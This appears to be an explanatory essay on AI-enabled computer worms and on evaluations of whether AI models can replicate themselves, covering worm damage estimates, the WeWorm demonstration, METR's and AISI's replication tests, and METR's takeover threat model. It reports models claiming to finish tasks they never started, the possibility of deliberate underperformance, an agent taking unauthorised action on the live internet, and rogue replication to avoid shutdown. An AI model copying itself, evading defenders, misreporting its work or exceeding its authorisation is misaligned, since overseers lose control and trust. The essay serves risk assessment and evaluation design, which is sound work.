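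Both worms could have done much more damage. WannaCry had its kill switch, and NotPetya's creators designed it to spread only within networks. In a very simple extrapolation, Halstead and Righetti estimate that if WannaCry had kept doubling every 1.2 hours for another 13 hours, it would have infected 444 million computers and cost $3.9 trillion. This ignores the defenders' response and the slowdown as a worm runs out of new hosts. They also consider a case in which NotPetya destroys 5% of the world's computers, the share it reportedly destroyed in Ukraine. They put the replacement cost at $25 billion, although 100 million computers at their assumed $500 each would cost $50 billion.

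They give more weight to scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's, in which a worm encrypts roughly 30 to 73 million computers and costs $85 billion to $193 billion. They conclude that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms would have cost around $100 billion, and take $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm released today. That limit depends a good deal on one insurer's scenarios, which are based on partly opaque methods and assume that the worm arrives by email.

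### The survey

Halstead and Righetti conducted the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The first wave, in July and August 2025, included eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. A second wave that winter included 13 superforecasters but only four experts. Respondents received a 16-page briefing that left out Halstead and Righetti's own estimates.

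The main question asked respondents to imagine a study showing that frontier AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone and full time for three months, to develop elite exploits. Respondents were also to assume that anyone could download the models and that the models had no safeguards.

In this scenario, the median expert estimated a 41% chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, 3.5 times the estimate without further AI progress. The median superforecaster's estimate tripled to 15%. Expected damage from all such worms that year rose from $15 billion to $67 billion for the experts and from $10 billion to $33 billion for the superforecasters. The risk model gives a smaller increase, of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

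Halstead and Righetti consider the respondents' starting figures implausibly high, since large data-damaging worms cost only about $1 billion a year on average between 2009 and 2025. The three- to fivefold increase is probably more informative than the dollar amounts, but the sample was small and consisted of experts the authors could easily reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study. Nobody can check the accuracy of most of the forecasts, because they concern a hypothetical event.

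### Whether elite exploits are the bottleneck

The forecast assumes that developing an elite exploit is much harder than building the rest of a worm. The National Security Agency reportedly spent nearly a year finding the flaw behind EternalBlue and writing the exploit, while criminals now sell ransomware payloads like WannaCry's for about $1,000. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, and that price would collapse if ordinary hackers could produce one. The only two major worm attacks since 2009 came within 11 weeks of the leak of the agency's tools.

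This is good evidence that elite exploits are scarce, but weaker evidence that they are the only serious obstacle. Once EternalBlue had leaked, anyone could download it. Yet both damaging worms came from states, and North Korea's WannaCry was full of errors. An unknown developer did build a worm, EternalRocks, from seven of the leaked tools within about a month, but it had no destructive payload. Halstead and Righetti accept that the remaining steps could still hold back less skilled attackers.

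The historical estimate also rests on little evidence. Two attacks in about 16 years imply a 13% chance per year, but both followed the same leak, so they are closer to one event than to two independent ones. The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low.

Guan and colleagues argue that an adaptive worm can spread through "common, real-world corporate network vulnerabilities", and the worm they built in Toronto mostly did so. To reach ten million machines, a fixed worm with one exploit needs that exploit to work on all of them. An adaptive worm could in principle reach the same number through a thousand weaknesses, each present on a different 10,000 machines.

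The two positions are compatible. A worm may need an elite exploit to cross the internet in hours, but not to spread through company networks over weeks. NotPetya, which spread only within networks, shows that the second kind of worm can be extremely costly. But its creators got into many networks at once by first compromising accounting software that most Ukrainian companies used. The Toronto experiment took place inside a single undefended network, so it did not show how an adaptive worm would get into thousands of organisations.

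### Which estimates apply to adaptive worms

Halstead and Righetti exclude agentic worms that rewrite their own code from their damage estimates. This wording does not cover every adaptive worm, since one could vary its attacks without changing its code. The exclusion still makes sense, because the estimates assume that the worm's author has to supply the exploit.

The survey also acknowledges that worms without elite exploits might do comparable harm, including worms that combine many weaker exploits and agentic worms that change their code to get around defences. Its damage estimates don't cover these worms, which it says need separate study and might become possible with AI before AI can develop elite exploits.

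Of the figures from past worms, the cost per infection applies best to adaptive AI agents, because repairing a wiped server costs a company about the same however the worm got in. Estimates of that cost vary, though, from about $2,600 per machine in the Lloyd's scenarios to $17,000 for NotPetya.

Estimates of how willing hobbyists and professionals are to release a worm should also apply to adaptive agents, because these groups are so large that somebody would probably release any destructive worm they could build. States and criminal groups are harder to judge. The low figures for them partly reflect the difficulty of controlling a worm. NotPetya hit Russian companies, and Conficker attracted so much attention that its creators never used it for a major attack. A worm that could choose its victims might seem safer to release, unless its creators feared that it would choose badly.

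The estimates of who can build a worm do not apply to adaptive worms, which require a capable model and a good harness instead of an elite exploit. The three- to fivefold increase does not apply either, because respondents were estimating the effect of making elite exploits easier to develop. The $150 billion upper limit is also unsafe to reuse because it comes from scenarios about worms with fixed ways of spreading.

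### WeWorm

AI is also making fixed worms easier to build. *WeWorm* (2026), by the American security company Calif, describes a worm that spreads through calls on WeChat, the messaging app that almost everyone in China uses. Calif demonstrated it on three phones. The first phone called the second and took over its WeChat account while it was still ringing, without the owner having to answer. The second phone then did the same to the third. The worm worked on Android phones and iPhones.

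Calif reports that its team, working with AI, found the flaw and wrote the first exploit in about two days, then built the worm in another week. Its dated timeline is longer, running from 23 July, when its engineers learned of the flaw, to 11 August, when they finished the polished demonstration, although WeChat banned their accounts for several days in between. The claim of under two weeks therefore seems to refer to working time. Calif says a worm on this scale used to take a larger team months.

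WeWorm falls just short of being an elite exploit. It needs no action from the victim and could reach far more than ten million phones, but it controls only the WeChat account unless the attacker combines it with other flaws. The caller must also be on the victim's friend list, which is a weak barrier once the attacker has taken over a friend's account.

The risk model's results depend heavily on the chance that professionals build the rest of the worm, so it matters that turning the exploit into a worm took a week. But WeWorm's creators were more than moderately skilled hackers. Their company, Calif, is led by Thai Duong, who is known for earlier security work at Google (Kantra, 2026, *AI created worm could have hacked millions of people*). Calif says that AI did most of the work, while its team decided what to target and how to test it safely. The demonstration shows what specialists can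 do with AI, but it is much weaker evidence for Calif's warning that less skilled people can now do the same.

WeWorm also has the weakness of other fixed worms, because it relied on one flaw. By 28 August, Tencent, which owns WeChat, had blocked the exploit for every user from its own servers, so the fix did not depend on a billion people installing an update. The Next Web's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm* reports that Tencent has no reason to believe the flaw affected any users.

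The surveyed experts had not expected such rapid progress. The median expert expected AI to bring elite exploits within reach of a quarter of moderately skilled hackers in the early 2030s. But Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on one set of Firefox flaws, while Anthropic's later Mythos model produced 181. Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative and say that a freely available model with Mythos's capabilities and no safeguards might already meet their threshold.

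### Worms that choose their victims or persist

Damage estimates extrapolated from WannaCry and NotPetya mostly multiply the number of infections by an average cost. This works reasonably well for a worm that infects whatever it can, because the infected machines are a rough sample of vulnerable ones. But it underestimates the damage from a program that looks for the machines whose loss would harm their owners most.

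The shipping company Maersk came close to losing all its data to NotPetya. A server in Ghana with a backup copy of essential network information survived because a power cut had taken it offline. Destroying that server would have added only one machine to the infection count, but might have made the company's recovery far harder. Halstead and Righetti observe that a company may have to shut down once perhaps a tenth of its machines are infected. A worm that selects its targets might force a shutdown with far fewer infections.

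Attackers also have a financial reason to be selective. WannaCry collected about $250,000 in ransom, while North Korean hackers stole $81 million in a targeted attack on Bangladesh's central bank. If AI-driven worms make tailored attacks as cheap as indiscriminate ones, as Guan and colleagues expect, attackers may have less reason to imitate WannaCry.

Selecting targets doesn't always make a worm more costly. Stuxnet had a very specific target and did limited economic damage, although its political effects may have been important. A program might also steal secrets without interrupting anyone's business. Halstead and Righetti exclude espionage and political harm, so their figures would leave out much of the harm such a program did.

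The estimates for 2017 mainly cover lost business and repairs after a single outbreak, but a persistent program could infect the same machines repeatedly. Suppose an adaptive worm infects 10,000 machines, and cleaning each one costs $3,000. The first clean-up costs $30 million. If the worm returns to every machine four times and each has to be cleaned again, the total is $150 million, before counting lost business. A model of the first attack in a year would also need a rule for deciding when that attack had ended.

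### Rough numbers and intuition

Halstead and Righetti do not claim much precision for their estimates. They argue that people who refuse to give numbers still have to make decisions, and that the intuitions they rely on can be just as biased. Explicit estimates let others see which assumption they disagree with, and even an answer correct only to within a factor of ten may help someone decide how seriously to take a risk.

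The paper estimates a 4% chance that at least one team of experienced hackers would release a destructive worm if it could. In the survey, the median expert estimate was 60% and the median superforecaster estimate was 90%. People who agreed that the overall risk was "serious" could have missed this disagreement. Further research on criminal groups might help to resolve it.

This is a convincing argument for making an estimate, but not for applying it to a different kind of worm. Using the $150 billion limit for adaptive worms relies on an intuitive judgement that the two kinds are similar, and the number makes that judgement harder to notice. It would be better to keep the estimate's structure and replace the parts that do not fit. The chance of assembling an AI model and harness that can spread could replace the chance of developing an elite exploit, and the damage estimate could cover different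 kinds of victim and lengths of outbreak. The first results would probably be even less certain than the existing ones, but they would apply to adaptive worms.

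## Testing AI models for the ability to replicate

To estimate the chance that somebody could assemble a model and harness that spread, an assessor needs evidence about what models can do. This evidence comes mainly from replication evaluations, which test whether an AI model can set up working copies of itself on other computers. Some evaluators have the model attempt the whole job, as Palisade did. Others split the job into parts and test them separately, which is easier to do safely, but they must then infer what the model could do outside the test.

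### METR's twelve tasks

Much of this work goes back to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for four abilities of an AI system: making money; using money or other resources to get more computing power; installing its weights and harness on new systems and improving itself; and recognising when a strategy is failing and adopting another.

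Kinniment and colleagues warn that once a system has these abilities, it becomes much harder to bound what else it can do, because thousands of copies might run for years, train themselves further and build themselves better harnesses. They did not count a system's ability to steal its own weights from the developer among these abilities, because they wanted the bound to hold even if somebody else leaked the weights.

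Researchers gave 12 tasks to four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude. The tasks ranged from finding a password among some files to carrying out a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part. All were meant to be easier than replicating in the real world, so a system able to replicate should manage most or all of them. When an agent refused a task, a person rewrote the refusal and let it continue, because the researchers were testing ability rather than willingness.

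The agents succeeded in nine of their 48 runs, and all nine successes were on four of the simplest tasks. One agent researched the wrong person for its phishing email because that person had the same name as the target. Another had to make its harness restart after a crash, but wrote a command that would have shut the harness down. One of the four agents got stuck in a loop, trying nothing new, in more than half of the tasks it failed. No task separately tested the fourth ability, changing strategy after a failure, but the agents' lack of it explains many of the results. Pan and colleagues later noted that only three of the 12 tasks concerned the copying process, and that none tested it from start to finish.

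Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate, but that their tests could not rule out this ability in the next generation of models. They had already seen inexpensive further training improve GPT-4's results. The released version, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than an earlier version.

### RepliBench

AISI built RepliBench in 2025 by adapting fault tree analysis, an engineering method in which analysts start with a failure and work backwards to everything that would have to happen first. AISI used this method to derive its four areas of ability, from obtaining weights to keeping access to new computers, and divided them into 20 families of tasks. It reports 65 individual tasks in one part of its account and 86 in another. The agents work in an isolated environment, mostly with simulated banks,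 cloud companies and other services.

AISI tested seven leading models. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when only the hardest version of each task counted. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds on only 7% of independent attempts would score about 52% (1 − 0.93¹⁰). This is a fair measure for a program that can keep trying unnoticed, but it overstates the program's chances if the first failure alerts somebody.

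The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at a simple identity check that required a selfie and a matching photograph of a fake identity card. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to extract weights protected by more realistic security.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks results on 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They still did better at getting money and computing power than at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. These scores are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since, so the scores are better evidence of a trend than of what current models can do.

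### Inferring inability from a failed task

Evaluators who test components can use a failure to argue that a model is safe in this respect:

1. To replicate, a model has to complete certain steps.
2. This model cannot complete one of them.
3. Therefore it cannot replicate.

The argument is valid, so its soundness depends on the two premises. AISI cautiously concludes that, given its analysis of what replication requires, a model that cannot perform all the tasks "likely" cannot replicate.

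The identity check shows how the first premise can fail. A model must pass one to open an account and rent a server, but the Toronto worm broke into machines instead, so it needed no account, money or photograph. A program that steals its computing power and uses an open-weight model can avoid most of what AISI tests in two of its four areas, weights and resources, but it must be good enough at hacking to get hold of suitable machines.

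An evaluator could fix the premise by requiring the model to fail at every way of completing a step. The evaluator would then have to list those ways, which is as hard as listing an agent's routes into a computer. Testing each way separately can also understate the model's overall chance of success. If a model has three independent ways past an obstacle and a 10% chance of succeeding at each, it will usually fail a test of any one of them, but it has about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of getting past the obstacle if it tries all three.

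However an AI agent gets into a new machine, it must put a harness there, start it and connect it to a working model. Repeated failure at one of these steps is therefore much better evidence of safety than failure at an identity check. According to AISI's figures, models were also weakest at these later steps in 2025, so their failures were stronger evidence of safety than the identity-check example alone would suggest. However, models in both the Fudan and Palisade experiments installed and started working copies, which weakens that evidence.

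The second premise is that a model that fails a test cannot do the task. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier evaluators underestimated small models because they tested them without enough supporting information. They give the example of a model that correctly works out that a web server has a certain kind of flaw but fails the test because it cannot recall the exact syntax needed to exploit it. If the harness supplies that syntax, the model may succeed, and the information may also prompt it to recall related things it learned in training.

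The Toronto result is strong evidence for this, but a better harness is not always easy to find. AISI found that the best outside harnesses raised success rates on a standard set of software tasks by almost 40% in late 2024, but that the advantage had since shrunk. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, OpenAI's own Codex harness did considerably worse than METR's in preliminary results. A failed test is therefore most informative about a model if the evaluators have tried several harnesses, including one built for the task.

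A model may also fail because it does not fully attempt the task. In RepliBench, AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they had not started, refuse after identifying the environment as simulated, and skip parts that seemed unethical. It would be more worrying if a model deliberately did badly to hide an ability. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its tests for models reasoning about doing this and found none, though the search could have missed a model that did not write such reasoning down.

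A failure is still evidence, and an assessor can roughly estimate how much it matters. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can replicate, and expects it to fail a certain task 10% of the time if it can and 80% of the time if it can't. After a failure, the assessor should lower the estimate to about 3%. But if a model able to replicate would fail half the time, because it would normally avoid that step or because the harness is poor, the same failure lowers the estimate only to about 14%.

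### Inferring ability from a passed task

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and set a test that is too easy. If they plant a flaw in every target and leave out the defenders, success shows only that a model can exploit a flaw when one is guaranteed to exist and no one is watching for attacks. In the example above, a pass would raise the assessor's estimate from 20% to about 53%. If the test were so easy that 60% of models unable to replicate would also pass, the estimate would rise to only about 27%.

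Passing each part separately is also easier than doing the whole job. A model that completes each of four stages 60% of the time will complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), if the stages are independent and it gets one attempt at each. The small models that Zhou and Freeman tested had this weakness. AISI therefore does not claim that a model that passed every RepliBench task could replicate.

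The model would also have to avoid attention throughout. If each of 50 actions has a 2% chance of alerting a defender, the chance that at least one does is about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A test without defenders does not measure this risk.

Agents tend to do worse in messy situations than in tests, even when no one opposes them. METR observes that agents able to solve many hour-long programming problems have made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. Replicating on strangers' computers is probably at least as messy as either task.

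These overestimates don't cancel out the underestimates from poor harnesses and unnecessary steps. Nobody knows the size of either error, and both can affect the same score. A model might fail RepliBench's identity check, a step it could have avoided, and pass a copying task that would have been much harder on a real network.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* that in most tests, the model is told to replicate. A pass therefore gives little information about whether the model would copy itself unprompted.

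More realistic tests would help with several of these problems, but they are riskier to run. AISI runs some of its hacking tests with access to the open internet and some of the models' safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one such test in July 2026, in which an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a single challenge. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The test had nothing to do with replication, but a similar lapse in a replication test could leave a working replica on somebody else's machine. Simulated defenders on an isolated network are a safer way to add realism, even if they are less inventive than real ones.

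### Measuring adaptation

A model could do well on RepliBench by repeating one method that works. The score would show that it can copy itself, but not whether it could keep spreading after defenders responded. Testing whether it could keep spreading would require different measurements, preferably on a continuous scale. METR (2024) asked that evaluations of autonomy use evenly spaced measures instead of a single threshold, so that evaluators can forecast progress and say how far a model is from a dangerous level. It also asked evaluators to specify the test in advance and let outsiders check the results.

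The most direct measurement is how often an agent recovers in a closed-route test, in which testers block the route it is using mid-run. Testers should also run an ordinary script with the same tools through the test, since a harness may contain prewritten alternatives that make a fixed program look adaptive. If an agent recovers from each closure with probability a, and other ways in remain, it will survive an average of a/(1 − a) closures before getting stuck. That is one closure if a is 50%, four if 80% and nine if 90%. Defenders could use this figure to judge how much patching one flaw at a time would achieve.

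Testers can use flaws disclosed after the model's training ended to measure how well the agent uses new information, since the model can't have memorised them. They could run the agent once with the public description of the flaw and once without it. The difference would show how much the description helps, and therefore how many more routes the agent might gain after release. The Toronto team included three flaws of this kind. Such a test soon goes out of date, because the next model's training data may include the same flaws, so testers need a steady supply of new ones.

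Evaluators should also report the time and computing power needed for each working replica, including failed attempts, because assessors can't work out from the success rate alone whether an outbreak would grow. Suppose an attempt takes four hours on one processor and one in four succeeds. A replica with its own processor then makes a new copy every 16 hours on average. If defenders remove replicas after an average of 12 hours, each replica makes an average of 0.75 copies and the outbreak dies out. If a model succeeds half the time instead, each replica makes a copy every eight hours, or 1.5 before removal, and the outbreak grows.

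The result depends on how long the testers let the agent work. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens for each attempt at its software tasks, and found that going beyond five million helped only modestly. Another agent might keep improving well past that point, and testers who set a small budget would then wrongly conclude that it couldn't do the task when it only needed more tokens.

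Testers need to follow the copies for several generations. Suppose the first replica makes two copies, and the replicas in each later generation make, on average, 20% fewer copies than those in the generation before.

| Generation | Copies made by each replica | Replicas in this generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 4.2 |
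| 5 | 0.66 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 2.3 |

A test that stops after two generations can show growth even in an outbreak that would later die out. Success fell at each hop in one of Palisade's chains, while Anthropic's small models did better when earlier copies left them notes, so success could rise or fall in later generations. Testers should give every generation equally difficult targets, because otherwise a decline may only mean that the replicas have run out of easy machines.

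### How METR ranks the risk

METR is concerned about what it calls rogue replication, meaning that AI systems can acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of people, and can avoid being shut down. In its review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treats this as one of two main developments that could lead to a serious risk of AI takeover. The other is AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold. If AI systems can do neither, METR thinks the risk of takeover is probably low, though it acknowledges other possible paths, such as sabotage inside AI companies.

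METR judged rogue replication very unlikely within six months. It relied mainly on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes on software tasks. METR's aggressive extrapolation gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it thought most reasonable methods would give less than 20 hours. It considered such horizons too short for an AI system that would have to run a complicated operation while hiding from the police and fraud investigators.

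That judgement no longer applies. It covered only the six months to spring 2026, and public models have since passed 20 hours on METR's tasks. This doesn't show that they can replicate, because METR used 20 hours as a level below which it thought the danger was small, not as the level at which replication becomes possible. The review also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not independently verified, including that nobody had suppressed the model's relevant abilities.

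A few months after METR's review, the Toronto team showed that a modest open-weight model could spread through a test network for a week. This is compatible with METR's finding, because METR asked whether an AI system could keep its resources while people tried to take them away, and the Toronto worm had no opposition. But a low time horizon on software tasks evidently does not rule out copying between poorly defended machines, particularly when a person writes a good harness and starts the worm.

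METR's *Progress Report* (2026) finds that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

### Replication in Anthropic's safety policy

Developers' safety policies connect test results to decisions about models. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, included a threshold for early signs of autonomous self-replication, defined as an overall success rate of 50% on a list of tasks. Pan and colleagues note that Anthropic's interpretation of METR's concept put more weight on offensive abilities such as exploiting security flaws and deceiving people.

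If the ability is defined by the test, a model that fails because of a poor harness counts as below the threshold, even if it could pass with a better one. Anthropic ran into a version of this problem. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, it reported that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. The company believed the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. By then, it had replaced the original placeholder tasks with what it considered a stronger test, based on work that would take an expert two to eight hours (Anthropic, 2026).

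The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 sets thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for automated research, but none for replication itself. The misaligned AI threshold comes closest. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that can act independently and deceptively enough to plausibly carry out sabotage that leads to catastrophe later. Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a system might interfere with the training of its successors.

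The policy also no longer ties each threshold to a fixed score. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety instead. For misaligned AI, that argument may at first rest largely on what a model is unable to do. A failed replication task could still form part of the argument, though it is difficult to infer inability from a failure. The change at least lets developers explain why a particular failure matters, which a pass mark of 50% did not.

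A threshold for sabotage inside an AI company is of little use against an adaptive worm that somebody builds from an open-weight model. Anthropic's policy governs Anthropic's models, and the Toronto worm worked without one. Assessing the risk from such worms requires testing open-weight models in the best available harness, and repeating the tests when better models or harnesses become available. AISI already includes open-weight models in its replication evaluations, but its published scores come from simplified tasks and do not measure whether a model can find another route when one is closed.
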